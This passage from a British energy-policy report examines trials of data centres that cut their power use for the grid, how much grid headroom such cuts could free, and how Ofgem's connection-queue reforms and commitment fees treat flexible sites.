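In May 2025, Emerald AI also ran Conductor on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, an older type, in one of Oracle's commercial data centres in Phoenix. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, required the cluster to reduce its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours and then return gradually without rising above its earlier level. It did this on 1 May and 3 May, when demand on each utility's system was at its peak.

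The researchers also re-enacted an August 2020 emergency in California, asking for a 15% cut in power use and then a further 10%. In all, they ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs. Colangelo and colleagues report that Conductor met the power target and every job's service terms in every experiment.

The jobs were more varied than the fine-tuning in London. They included training models from scratch, and inference made up between 10% and 50% of each mix, but Conductor slowed only the kinds of inference that could wait, not real-time inference. The researchers also studied each job's power use in advance, which a cloud company could not always do with a new customer's work. In London, Conductor had to learn these patterns as the jobs ran.

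The Phoenix trial provides no evidence about larger sites, because its cluster was about the same size as London's. Its 256 A100 chips typically draw up to about 400 watts each, or roughly 100 kW in total. The researchers measured power only at the chips, and they say larger trials with readings from the full data centre are still needed.

### Moving work from Virginia to Illinois

An operator that cannot delay a live service may be able to run it somewhere else. Williams and colleagues tested this with two Oracle data centres, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, Illinois. Each had a 60 kW cluster of 80 NVIDIA H100 chips running the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Software sent each request to one cluster or the other, depending on how quickly each was responding.

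The researchers lowered the power limit on the Ashburn chips over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the software sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. The average wait for the first word of an answer increased by about 30 milliseconds in Ashburn, which a user would be unlikely to notice. The wait also rose briefly in Chicago, until the cluster began using more chips.

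This is the best evidence so far that a data centre serving live users could reduce its demand. It is limited, because the test moved only about 10% of the traffic, and 3.1 kW is about 5% of one small cluster's power. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although the researchers call the traffic "live". They also report the average delay, which can hide much longer waits for a few users.

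The method depends on spare chips at a second site. In Britain, that site would need to be outside the area where the network was short of capacity. Moving work from London to Scotland could relieve an overloaded substation in London, but it would do little during a national shortage of generation, because the Scottish site would use more power instead. An operator would then have to move the work abroad, which some customers might not allow.

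### Larger trials in the United States

Aurora, a 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, is due to host the first full-size test. Digital Realty, a large data centre developer, is building it, and NVIDIA is installing Emerald AI's software there. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) gives Aurora's floor area as roughly 815,000 square feet.

Aurora is behind schedule. When the partners announced it in October 2025, Latitude Media reported that it would open in the first half of 2026. By March, Fortune expected it to open later in the year, once a series of pilots had succeeded. In August, SiliconANGLE still reported that it would open before the end of 2026. EPRI plans to test nearly 100 MW of flexible load there late in the year.

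As of early December, the partners do not seem to have announced an opening or published results. NVIDIA promoted flexible data centres in a press release on 1 December, but did not mention Aurora in its summary of the news.

When Emerald AI announced its August funding, it said its technology already "runs commercially at full data center scale", according to ESG Today's *Data Center Power Solutions Startup Emerald AI Raises $150 Million*. No published measurements appear to support this yet. In another announcement, carried by Latitude Media, Emerald AI reported a test in Oregon in which a cluster responded to a simulated emergency for 24 hours and adjusted its power use to Californian electricity prices. The emergency response lasted more than twice as long as the longest cut in London, but the company still described Aurora as the next step up to commercial scale.

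The other large trial is in Santa Clara, California, where the city owns the utility, Silicon Valley Power. Data centres use 60% of the utility's electricity, according to The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand — and Soon Will Also Manage It*. The City of Santa Clara says the first site will operate at a "multi-megawatt scale" and respond to the utility's signals when demand peaks. The utility also wants to learn how flexibility could help it connect data centres in phases as their demand grows, a question close to the one British network companies face. It announced the pilot on 21 April 2026 and does not seem to have published any results yet.

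The Santa Clara pilot should provide better evidence about real work than the London trial, because the site runs NVIDIA's own AI jobs. It may be less informative about tenants. BeBeez reports that Centersquare, a data centre company, runs the building, so the landlord and the user are separate. But the user, NVIDIA, is an investor in Emerald AI and has good reason to cooperate. An ordinary tenant might need a discount to accept the same interruptions.

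### Could there be a common test?

Even with good results from Aurora, a British network company would need a way to judge whether another data centre could do the same. EPRI published a possible starting point, Flex MOSAIC, on 24 March 2026. It uses six measures of a large customer's flexibility to define five classes, each suited to certain grid needs. The classes do not depend on the technology, so a data centre could qualify by slowing its jobs, using batteries or both.

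EPRI used the framework to design the London tests, then used the results to improve it. The table applies the framework's six measures to the earlier substation example and compares them with the evidence from London.

| Flex MOSAIC measure | What the substation would need | What London showed |
|---|---|---|
| Notification time | No notice, since a transformer can fail without warning | Several cuts with no notice |
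| Depth | 40% of the whole site's demand | Up to 40% of IT load |
| Ramp behaviour | A cut before the other transformer overheats | Surprise cuts in under 30 to 70 seconds |
| Duration | Until demand falls or engineers restore the transformer | Just over ten hours, for a 10% cut |
| Frequency of use | Rare, but perhaps several times in a bad winter | Four events in ten hours |
| Availability | Whenever other customers draw more than 140 MW | Five days in December |

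Availability is the hardest of these to show in a short trial. The data centre would have to be able to cut its power use whenever the substation was heavily loaded, for the years it took the third transformer to arrive. Its mix of jobs could change completely in that time.

More than 50 organisations have signed an open letter supporting Flex MOSAIC, up from just over 30 at its launch. EPRI lists Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Siemens among them, along with several American grid bodies. A Flex MOSAIC class describes what a data centre offers to do, but a network company would still need proof that the data centre could do it, such as repeated tests with a meter at the connection point. EPRI is still collecting feedback on the framework and working out how planners could use the classes in their network studies.

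## How much room on the grid could flexible data centres free?

Network companies size their equipment for the busiest hours of the year, so a substation that is full on a January evening may be half empty on a summer night. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius base their case for faster connections on this difference. They say the British grid lacks the headroom for gigawatt-scale data centres "during the highest-demand hours of the year". A data centre that could cut its demand in those hours could use the spare capacity the rest of the time.

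Whether the grid has room for a new data centre depends on how much the centre must cut its power use, for how long and how often. Peaks in demand can be very short. In South Africa, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the highest 3% of demand occurs in 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If customers could together remove that 3%, the country would not have to build equipment it would hardly ever use. The busy hours at a British substation may last much longer, and they vary between substations.

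### A 100 MW site with 60 MW of headroom

The substation in the earlier example has two 240 MW transformers, and its existing customers draw 180 MW at peak. Allowing for the loss of one transformer, it has 60 MW of headroom. A 100 MW data centre fits if it can cut its facility load by 40%.

The London trial, however, measured cuts in IT load. Suppose the computers use 80 MW of the site's 100 MW, and cooling and other equipment use a constant 20 MW. A 40% cut in IT load then saves 32 MW and leaves the site drawing 68 MW, which is still above the 60 MW limit. To reach 60 MW, the computers would have to halve their power use. Power caps alone can't cut much further, because chip makers usually specify a minimum cap of around 50%, according to Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*. Beyond that, the operator has to pause jobs.

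If the headroom is only 30 MW, batteries or generators on the site must cover the difference.

| Headroom at peak | Cut | Demand after the cut | Power needed from batteries or generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 40% of facility load | 60 MW | None |
| 60 MW | 40% of IT load only | 68 MW | 8 MW |
| 30 MW | 40% of facility load | 60 MW | 30 MW |
| 30 MW | 40% of IT load only | 68 MW | 38 MW |

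Supplying 30 MW through a four-hour evening peak takes 120 megawatt-hours (MWh) of stored energy, and ten hours takes 300 MWh.

A data centre that can cut its whole demand by a fraction *f* can be as large as the headroom divided by (1 − *f*). A 40% cut lets 60 MW of headroom serve a 100 MW site, and a 30% cut lets it serve an 86 MW site. Because flexibility multiplies the headroom a substation already has, it adds little capacity where there is almost no headroom. Pure Data Centres Group, a developer that contributed to Morstyn and colleagues' article, says that grid utilisation at peak can exceed 95% in the busiest data centre areas of Britain and Ireland. If the example substation were 95% full, it would have 12 MW left, and a 100 MW data centre would have to cut its demand by 88%.

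The data centre also leaves less headroom for other sites. If a second 100 MW site connected to the same substation, the two would have to share 60 MW at peak, so each would need to cut its demand by 70%.

Cuts of that size are well beyond the trial's maximum of 40%, but they can be required under a non-firm connection, which lets the network company cut the customer's supply by up to 100%. The data centre must then stop work or run on its own power. Many could run on their own power for a while. The Uptime Institute, whose reliability tiers are widely used in the industry, recommends 72 hours of backup power for a Tier 3 site and 96 hours for Tier 4, as Morstyn and colleagues report. Software like Emerald AI's would still help by making the backup last longer. A 200 MWh battery could run the whole 100 MW site for two hours, or for three hours and 20 minutes if the site first cut its demand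 by 40%.

### Cutting before a fault or after one

How often the data centre has to cut its power use depends on whether it acts before a fault or after one. To guard against a fault in advance, it would have to cut whenever the substation's other customers drew more than 140 MW. If that happened for 200 hours a year, the site would give up at most 8,000 MWh, less than 1% of what it would use running at full power all year.

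If a data centre acted only after a fault, it could run at full power through peaks in demand and cut its use only when a transformer failed during one, which might not happen for years. The trial's partners prefer this arrangement, arguing that connection agreements could "rely on curtailment during these rare events" in place of extra equipment. The data centre would also lose much less computing work. But the remaining transformer would be overloaded until the cut took effect, so the network company would have to be certain of getting the cut in time.

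The Royal Academy of Engineering told the AI Energy Council, a forum of ministers, energy bodies and technology companies, in April that, according to IEA modelling, even 1% flexibility in data centre operations could accommodate all the growth projected worldwide to 2035 (AI Energy Council, 2026). This is plausible if it means 1% of the time, or 1% of the energy used in a year. It cannot mean 1% of a site's power, because a 100 MW site that could cut only 1 MW would still need 99 MW of headroom.

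If a transformer fails and there is no spare, the network company might need the data centre to cut its demand at every evening peak for months, rather than only on rare occasions. Morstyn and colleagues cite IEA figures showing that average lead times for transmission cables and transformers have nearly doubled since 2021 in Europe and the United States. The London trial was too short to test repeated cuts over months.

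### Limits on the wider network

A substation may have spare capacity while the lines that bring power into its region do not. The tested cuts could ease this kind of limit, but only at sites that draw power through the overloaded line. A single site also has to be large to make much difference, and many in the queue are. NESO told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee in written evidence that 40 of the 173 data centre projects waiting for a transmission connection were between 500 and 1,500 MW. A 1,000 MW site that cut its demand by 40% would take 400 MW off the lines supplying it. It would still need 600 MW of headroom at the busiest times, more than twice the rating of a transformer in the earlier example.

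A regional limit can also last longer than a daily peak. Engineers sometimes take a line out of service for weeks to maintain or replace it, which leaves less spare capacity on the remaining lines. A data centre could limit its demand for the whole period, but it would then be more like a site with a smaller connection than like one that makes occasional cuts.

### A winter evening

On a cold evening, the whole country may be short of generation. The location of a demand cut then matters much less, because most cuts save a similar amount of generation. The peak lasts a few hours, NESO can usually forecast it, and a data centre can move some of its work to the night. The longer London tests match this problem more closely than any other that flexible data centres might help with.

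Cutting data centre demand on winter evenings is not urgent yet. NESO expects enough surplus throughout the winter across a wide range of conditions, according to Electrical Review's *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast*. NESO also told the AI Energy Council that 6 GW of data centres was manageable and broadly in line with its plans for 2030, but going further would need more work. Cutting winter evening demand would therefore be most valuable as a way to avoid building power stations for growth beyond 6 GW.

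Modelling from continental Europe suggests that data centres could reduce the need for peak capacity by being flexible for fairly few hours a year. Agora Energiewende (2026), a think tank, worked with the consultancy Deloitte and found that requiring Europe's data centres to be flexible for 120 hours a year, or 1.4% of the time, would avoid the need for 4 GW of additional peak capacity. In one of the study's two scenarios, Agora assumes that data centres get a flexible connection in exchange for meeting minimum requirements. The 120 hours include using backup such as batteries as well as shifting work, so the result does not depend on software alone.

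The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), which summarises a Duke University report, also says that even modest cuts in electricity use at peak hours could substantially reduce the new generation the United States needs over the next decade.

But the benefit varies widely between grids. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) applies the same model to PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States, and to South Korea. The model divides data centre demand into firm load, flexible load and interruptible load. Flexible work can move to another site or to a later hour, but the data centre has to make it up within the same day. The table shows the change in total system cost compared with a grid where all data centre demand is firm.

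| Data centre demand | PJM | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| All flexible | −8.5% | −0.2% |
| All interruptible | −20.0% | −16.4% |
| 30% firm, 50% flexible, 20% interruptible | −6.3% | −0.3% |

Delaying work by a few hours saves a lot on one grid and almost nothing on the other, so we can't infer the value for Britain from an American study.

*Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility* (2026) models Britain's power stations and weather in 2035, simulating every hour of the year with 15 years of weather data. Capacity credit measures how much a resource helps to prevent power shortages, compared with perfectly reliable generation. The model adds flexibility one megawatt at a time and calculates how much it reduces expected shortages, treating rescheduled work separately from batteries. It assumes data centres will use 37 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, near the top of NESO's range of 20 to 41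 TWh. It also treats Britain as a "copperplate", on which power can flow anywhere without limit, so it can help NESO decide how many power stations the country needs but can't help a network company work out whether its grid has room for a particular data centre.

### Several days without wind

A spell of still weather is harder to cover than a single evening. *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility* takes its power station fleet from NESO's projections for 2035/36: 27.2 GW of gas, 3.9 GW of gas with carbon capture, 5.8 GW of nuclear and 2.8 GW of biomass. These total 39.7 GW, less than last winter's peak of 45 GW, and demand will probably have grown by then. When there is no wind, storage and imports have to cover much of the difference, and most batteries run down within hours.

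The ten-hour test would not cover a windless week, although the trial partners named it after the "doldrums". In its summary, EPRI more cautiously calls flexible data centres continuously dispatchable "at least for short periods of time".

Delayed work piles up. A data centre that normally runs at full power and cuts its work by 40% for five days falls two days behind. If it could then find 10% extra capacity, it would take 20 days to catch up. A site that was already using all its chips would never catch up, so it would have to turn work away or send it abroad. A data centre could still lower the daily peaks by cutting its demand each evening and catching up overnight, but this would save very little energy over the week.

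On-site generators can run for longer, and a site with the 72 or 96 hours of backup that the Uptime Institute recommends could get through much of a windless spell. But operators have traditionally chosen diesel generators, and members of the AI Energy Council warned that relying on diesel would cause environmental and permitting problems.

### A sudden fault

When asked to cut its power use without warning, the London cluster took from under 30 seconds to 70 seconds, which is too slow for the first moments after a large power station fails. The chips can respond faster. Morstyn and colleagues say operators can generally change the chips' power caps in less than a second. Pausing a large job is slower because the software has to save its progress and later reload it, which can take more than a minute for a language model. A data centre's backup batteries take over within milliseconds of a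 grid fault, and diesel generators need 10 to 30 seconds to start.

With an automatic trigger, a site could use its batteries for the first few seconds while it lowered its power caps, then pause jobs if it needed a deeper cut. The trial did not test this combination.

The partners call emergency response "one of the strongest arguments" for connecting flexible data centres earlier. The argument works if the data centres can respond to the emergency that limits their connection, such as a failed transformer at the local substation. The trial re-enacted a national loss of generation, and a quick response to that would not make any more room at a full substation.

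### Why a cut in London does not use Scottish wind

Britain curtailed 8.3 TWh of wind power in 2024, according to the AI Energy Council's minutes. That is more than the 7.6 TWh that all its data centres used in 2025, by a NESO estimate quoted in *The grid's new best friend*, an explainer from the renewable energy trade body REA. The Royal Academy of Engineering called the lost wind a significant untapped opportunity.

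Flexible data centres can use this wind only if they are in the right place. Scotland often generates more power than it needs, and the lines that carry the surplus south can reach their capacity when the wind is strong. NESO then has to pay some wind farms to generate less and pay power stations south of the bottleneck, usually gas-fired ones, to generate more.

When the lines from Scotland are full and wind farms there are switched off, a London data centre can cut its demand by 40 MW and a gas-fired power station in the south can generate 40 MW less. This saves gas, but the wind farms stay off because the lines are still full. If the data centre instead raises its demand by 40 MW because the weather is windy, the extra power has to come from south of the bottleneck, most likely from gas.

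Raising demand by 40 MW in Scotland does use surplus wind power that would otherwise be wasted, because the power does not have to cross the bottleneck. An operator with sites in both places could also cut gas use in the south by moving 40 MW of work from London to Scotland.

This casts some doubt on the trial's carbon test, in which the cluster used more power when the carbon intensity of British electricity was low. EPRI reports that this cut the associated emissions by more than 10%. But the signal was based on the national generation mix, which can look very clean on a windy night even when gas meets any extra demand in London. If EPRI used the national signal to calculate the saving, the true figure could be smaller. A regional signal that reflected bottlenecks would be a better guide for a real data centre.

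NESO expects that at most 20% of future data centre demand could locate in Scotland, even with strong incentives, because many data centres must be near their users or have other needs, such as telecoms links and water. NESO forecasts just over 20 TWh of data centre demand in 2030, so 20% would be about 4 TWh, half the wind energy curtailed in 2024. The amount of wind energy saved would be smaller, because data centres also run on still days, when there is no surplus to use. NESO warns that planners would have to consider security of supply on those days.

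A Scottish data centre would save the most wind power by running harder when there was a surplus and cutting back when there was not. To do that, it would need more chips than it could use on an average day, and AI chips are expensive to leave idle.

In *Flexible data centers reduce power system*, Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026) found that shifting demand away from peak hours lowered costs in every scenario they modelled. It also let power stations that run around the clock generate more. The shift reduced emissions on grids with a lot of renewable power but could raise them on grids with little. Britain has many wind farms, so flexibility should reduce its emissions, as long as the demand moves to where wind power is available.

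### Could data centres give back 2 GW?

When National Grid announced the London results, it said Britain was preparing for over 6 GW of data centres by 2030, and that AI data centres using the tested technology could free more than 2 GW for the grid when needed. The press release gives no calculation, but 2 GW is a third of 6 GW, which falls between the 30% and 40% cuts in the trial's emergency tests. Freeing that much would require a third of the country's data centre load to be flexible at the same moment, and every site to be running at full power beforehand, because sites can only cut power they are using.

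Data centres are unlikely to draw their full connected capacity all the time. NESO forecasts that Britain will have 5.2 GW of connected data centres in 2030, using just over 20 TWh a year, which is an average of about 2.3 GW, or 44% of capacity. At the same rate, 6 GW of data centres would draw an average of 2.6 GW, and a 2 GW cut would remove three-quarters of that demand. The rate was lower in 2025, when data centres used 7.6 TWh, an average of 0.9 GW, or 36% of the 2.4 GW of connected capacity reported by REA.

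Britain already has about 2 GW of data centres and will need around 6 GW in total by 2030, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). If the older sites cannot control their demand as the London cluster did, the other 4 GW would have to provide the whole cut.

The table shows how the saving shrinks under less generous assumptions. In the last three rows, IT equipment accounts for 80% of each site's demand and is the only equipment that slows down.

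| Assumption | Demand before the cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 GW at full power, cutting a third of total demand | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| All 6 GW at full power, cutting IT load by 40% | 6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| All 6 GW at 44% of capacity, cutting IT load by 40% | 2.6 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Only the new 4 GW can cut, at 44% of capacity, cutting IT load by 40% | 1.8 GW | 0.6 GW |

The savings in the last two rows may be too low for a winter evening, when demand could be above the annual average. AI sites may also be busier than other data centres. According to an ECA Insight report quoted by REA, they operate over 80% of the time for training AI models, but around 40% for inference. If the new 4 GW ran at 80% of capacity, the same 40% cut in IT load would save about 1 GW.

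All these figures assume that data centres can slow their computing jobs, and published estimates of how far they can do so differ widely. REA, again citing ECA Insight, says modern data centres can readily flex around 50% of their load, which would provide 1.6 to 3.3 GW in Britain by 2035. REA is a trade body that represents the industry, yet even its estimate is for five years later than National Grid's.

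At the other extreme, *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, an October 2026 announcement by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only around 3% of the world's data centre capacity will be able to shift its load by 2030. Ember expects 87% of capacity to run cloud services, company IT and AI inference, which have to respond to users immediately. It looked at nine large markets, including the UK, and found that shifting load could reduce peak demand by less than 0.6% in seven of them. On a peak of 45 GW, 0.6% would be 270 MW. If British data centres matched the global 3%, 6 GW of them could shift only 180 MW.

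Ember may be too strict about which work counts as flexible. Some inference can wait, as the Phoenix trial showed, and an operator can slow a job without moving it to another time or place. Ember's full report, *Data centres for grids*, says that data on the sector is limited and that it relied on assumptions from earlier research. The London trial cannot show how much of the work in British data centres is flexible, because Emerald AI and Nebius picked the jobs. That share is probably the most important unknown in the 2 GW claim, and nobody seems to have measured it.

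Ember sees more potential in on-site generation and storage. With enough of either, data centres could free 2 GW of grid capacity without slowing any computing jobs, although this flexibility would come from the batteries and generators, not the software tested in London.

A forthcoming paper from the research group Centre for Net Zero may give a better British estimate. At the April 2026 meeting of the AI Energy Council, the group agreed to share the paper, which covers flexibility options for delivering 6 GW. As of early December, the group does not appear to have published it.

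Even if data centres could really cut their demand by 2 GW, that would be a national total, spread over many sites. It would help on a winter evening, when a megawatt saved in London is worth about as much as one saved on Teesside, but a network company deciding whether to connect a data centre in London needs the savings to be in London. If all 6 GW of data centres were running at full power, they would still draw 4 GW after the cut.

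### How much sooner could data centres connect?

Morstyn and colleagues calculate that if data centres cut their peak demand by 30%, Britain could host as much new data centre demand in 2029 as it could otherwise host in 2035. This is one of the few British estimates of how much time flexibility could save.

One estimate uses NESO's projections of new transformers on the transmission network as a rough measure of how much demand the network could add. If data centres cut their demand by 30% at peak, 0.7 GW of new transformer capacity can serve 1 GW of data centres. The demand planned for 2035 would therefore fit once 70% of the transformers were ready, around 2029 on those projections.

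The authors call this an order-of-magnitude estimate. They point out that new demand also depends on power lines, power stations, local bottlenecks and system stability, which can't be measured by counting transformers. The estimate also assumes that data centres could use all the new transformer capacity, although electric cars, heat pumps and factories will need some of it. A developer whose site needs a new substation could save much less than six years, while one near a lightly used substation might be able to connect almost at once.

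Connecting data centres sooner could also benefit other customers. Boswall's *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend* estimates that reaching 6 GW of data centres by 2030 would save British consumers around £2 billion a year, because data centres would pay a share of the grid's fixed costs. The saving depends on how much electricity they buy, so cutting their demand for 1% of the year would barely reduce it. But the saving would shrink if connecting them required a lot of new network, because that would add to the fixed costs everyone shares.

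## Does agreeing to cut demand move a project forward in the queue?

Neither the present rules nor Ofgem's latest proposals give a data centre a better place in the queue for agreeing to cut demand. Agreeing can still bring an earlier connection date, because a site that accepts cuts may not have to wait for all the reinforcement that a firm connection would need. People often confuse an earlier date with a better place in the queue. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*, a law firm's guide to the reforms, describes flexible data centres as able to move "ahead in line and connect much sooner".

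### Connecting first from further back

The substation in the earlier example has 60 MW of headroom at peak. Suppose a factory that wants a firm 100 MW connection is ahead of a 100 MW data centre in the queue. The factory has to wait for a third transformer, but the data centre could in principle connect first on non-firm terms, shedding 40 MW if a transformer failed at peak. The factory would keep its place in the queue, and the network company would still have to build the transformer for it.

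Now suppose the factory wants only 60 MW. It can connect at once, and it takes all the headroom. The data centre behind it would have to shed all 100 MW after the same fault, instead of the 40 MW it would have shed if it were ahead of the factory. A flexible project therefore still benefits from a good place in the queue, because its place affects how much demand it must cut.

### What a project must prove

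Britain used to connect projects first come, first served. The recent reform, which officials call TMO4+, replaced this with "first ready and needed, first connected". Every project must now be ready to progress, and a generation or storage project must also match the government's plans for how much of each technology the country needs and where.

techUK points out that demand projects have to pass only the "ready" half of the test. The UK government says this requires evidence on land and planning. The test does not compare data centres by their effect on the grid, so a site that can shed 40% of its load within a minute needs the same evidence as a site that can shed none.

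When Ofgem asked for views on demand connections in February 2026, respondents' suggestions included a readiness test based on flexibility. In its July consultation, Ofgem rules out both this test and a stricter planning test. It proposes to leave the entry requirements as they are and check data centres' progress after they have accepted an offer.

A "needed" test for data centres may come later. In March, the government said it was considering regional targets for data centres, which would apply from the second application window after the queue reopens. It wants to encourage data centres in areas where the network has enough capacity. Such a test would favour sites in those areas, and a flexible site where capacity is short might gain nothing from it.

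The government is also considering whether very large users, such as data centres, should have to offer a minimum level of flexibility as a condition of connecting. This would not move one data centre ahead of another, since all would have to comply, but it might shorten the wait for all of them. Slaughter and May's *Market update on grid connections reform* explains that, in theory, NESO could plan on less cautious assumptions and let more demand connect quickly if it could order cuts when the system was under stress.

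The government has raised the idea of rewarding flexibility with earlier or cheaper grid access, mainly for demand projects other than data centres. Those projects would accept flexible terms voluntarily. The government also asked for views on incentives for data centres.

### Could NESO designate a flexible data centre?

NESO can designate individual projects, which gives them priority when it forms the queue and when other projects give up capacity. According to the government's summary of the rules, a project can qualify if it is critical to security of supply or to operating the system, would materially reduce constraint costs, is highly innovative, or has a very long lead time.

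Lowering constraint costs, the payments NESO makes to generators when power lines are full, looks like the most promising reason to move a flexible project forward in the queue, but a new data centre in London would not lower them. London is south of the bottleneck on power flowing from Scotland, so new demand there would add to these costs. Cutting the data centre's demand at the right times would limit the increase, but even a cut to zero would only return the system to where it would have been without the data centre.

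A Scottish data centre has a better case, because it can use wind power that would otherwise go to waste. In May, NESO's head, Fintan Slye, offered to help developers who want to build large data centres in Scotland. "It is actually helpful to the system to do that," he told an industry conference (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*).

The saving would still have to be material. A 100 MW site running at full power all year would use about 0.9 TWh, roughly a tenth of the wind energy that Britain curtailed in 2024. Only the energy it used while the lines were full would reduce constraint costs. A site that could use more power in those hours and less in others would have a stronger claim, but most of the benefit would come from its location.

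The other grounds seem weaker. Britain's first full-size flexible data centre might count as highly innovative, but one built after many others would not. On security of supply, a data centre's cuts mainly offset the demand it added. A site with batteries or generators that could export power to the grid would have a stronger case.

It is also doubtful whether NESO can use this power for a data centre. The government's consultation says that NESO and the network companies are "currently unable to prioritise specific demand projects". If so, designation has so far helped only other kinds of project, such as power stations and storage, and a data centre developer could not rely on it.

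### Priority for strategic projects

The government responded by proposing its own list, on which ministers would name the demand projects they consider strategically important. These would include AI Growth Zones, the areas where ministers want developers to build large AI data centres. NESO would then treat each listed project as if NESO had designated it.

NESO could reserve future capacity, a physical connection point and a placeholder in the queue for a listed project. It could also give the project capacity that others had released, and put it ahead of others when forming the queue after each application window. The law firm Burges Salmon says these projects "could leapfrog others in the queue". The changes would apply first to the transmission network, and separate rules for projects on the distribution networks would come later.

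The UK Government had already promised in November 2025 to reserve and reallocate grid capacity for AI Growth Zones. Projects would get this priority for their national importance, so a flexible data centre that was not one of the priority projects would not move forward in the queue.

Flexibility has since become one of the conditions for government help. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, sets tests that strategic data centres must meet to qualify for additional support. They must support a flexible energy system and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. They should also report each year on whether they take part in flexibility services. Alexander reports that the support includes reserved grid connections, extra power capacity and permission to generate power on site until the connection is ready.

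This is the closest that British policy comes to rewarding flexibility with a better place in the queue, but the Covenant's energy test does not specify a minimum cut, a response time or a number of hours. A data centre that sold a little flexibility each winter might pass as easily as one that could do everything the London cluster did. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports lawyers' concern that uncertainty over the conditions could complicate developers' investment decisions. Developers would find it hard to justify paying for more batteries without knowing how much flexibility the test requires.

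### Help with finding an earlier date

Selected projects can also get help from the Connections Accelerator Service, which the government launched as a pilot in December 2025. The service brings together NESO, Ofgem, the network companies and several parts of government to look for ways to connect important delayed projects sooner. By March it was helping data centres, manufacturers, prisons and hospitals. The government has promised the service's support to every AI Growth Zone.

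The service explores non-firm, phased and "profiled" connections. In a profiled connection, the permitted capacity would typically vary by time of day or season. The service has to work within the existing rules, and the government says its support does not guarantee an earlier connection date.

A developer's willingness to cut demand could help here. If the developer can tell the network company how far, how quickly and for how long its site can cut, engineers can look for a design that needs less reinforcement. They have fewer options if the developer insists on a firm connection. But the service cannot create spare capacity, and a site at a full substation might still get an offer that would let the network company cut the site's whole supply.

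The government says an earlier, informal version of the service secured or safeguarded more than £35 billion of investment. This figure is little help in estimating how many years a flexible data centre might save, because it measures investment and covers steelworks and battery factories as well as data centres.

### A commitment fee of up to £71.25 million

Ofgem's July proposals would make it much more expensive to hold a place in the queue. Developers would have to put up a commitment fee when they accept a connection offer for a data centre of 40 MW or more. The fee would apply to all such projects on the transmission network, and to those on the distribution networks that need an assessment of their effect on the transmission system.

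Ofgem proposes a fee between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, which is 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of building a data centre. For a 100 MW project, the upper figure comes to:

100 MW × £712,500 per MW = £71.25 million

The lower figure comes to £23.75 million. Both figures are high by international standards. Ofgem cites $50,000 per megawatt in Texas and €40,000 in Spain, but warns that differences between the schemes make them hard to compare.

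The developer could provide the money as cash, a bond or a letter of credit, and would get it back when the site connected. After accepting an offer, it would lose the whole fee if it abandoned the project, failed to progress as the rules required or changed the project to something other than a data centre. If it reduced its requested capacity, it would lose the fee on the megawatts it gave up.

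A developer could leave the queue without paying before it accepted an offer or before the fee came into force. If the fee later went up, the developer would have three months to withdraw and recover its money. Ofgem would use any forfeited fees to reduce transmission charges for consumers.

The formula makes no allowance for flexibility, because it multiplies the requested capacity by the same fixed rate whether that capacity is firm or non-firm. A data centre with 60 MW of firm capacity and 40 MW of non-firm would have to put up £71.25 million, the same as one with 100 MW of firm capacity. If the fee applied only to firm capacity, the first data centre would have to put up £42.75 million.

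Equal treatment fits Ofgem's aim of deterring speculation. A discount for non-firm capacity would make it cheaper for a speculator to hold a place in the queue for a connection it never intended to use.

Developers must also provide separate securities, which protect consumers if a network company starts work on a connection and the customer pulls out. These depend on the cost of the work, so a flexible site that needed less reinforcement should require smaller securities. Ofgem found that, under the current rules, the securities for a sample of data centres had a median value of 7.9% of the building cost, or about £75 million for an average 100 MW site.

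But this advantage may soon shrink. An industry panel has recommended a reform that would reduce the initial securities to an average of 0.2% of the building cost, or £1.9 million for the same site. If Ofgem approves the reform, the commitment fee will usually be much larger than the securities, and agreeing to cut demand will not reduce the fee.

### Why it would pay to decide early

The fee would encourage developers to work out how flexible their sites can be before they accept an offer. Suppose a developer accepts 100 MW, then finds it can manage with 60 MW from the grid by adding batteries and slowing some computing jobs. Giving up the other 40 MW would cost it £28.5 million at the upper rate, which it would have avoided by asking for 60 MW in the first place.

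The developer might instead keep all 100 MW and convert 40 MW of it from firm to non-firm. The requested capacity would stay the same, so the developer should not lose any of the fee. But Ofgem's list of contract changes does not cover this case, so developers would need a clear answer before relying on this option.

The fee would also make an earlier connection more valuable. Ofgem modelled a 100 MW data centre whose developer deposits the fee in cash at the end of 2026. The table gives the project's net present value, which is its expected income minus its costs, valued at that date.

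| Connection year | No fee | Fee at 2.5% of building cost | Fee at 7.5% of building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210 million | £205 million | £192 million |
| 2032 | £163 million | £153 million | £131 million |
| 2035 | £127 million | £113 million | £84 million |

Without a fee, connecting in 2029 instead of 2035 makes the project worth £83 million more. With the highest fee, the difference is £108 million, because the developer gets its deposit back six years sooner. A non-firm connection that brought the date forward would therefore save up to £25 million in the cost of holding the deposit. Ofgem's model does not include income lost when supply is cut, so a developer would have to subtract that from the benefit.

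### Progress checks along the way

Ofgem also wants data centres to prove at set stages that they are moving towards construction. These milestones would apply to sites with an IT load of 10 MW or more, so they would include some projects too small to be charged the fee.

Soon after accepting an offer, a developer planning to lease or sell its data centre would need a preliminary agreement with a likely customer. A company planning to run the site itself would have to show that it intended to do so. Both would later have to show that they had ordered equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers or switchgear. Before construction, they would need proof of finance and independent certification of the design.

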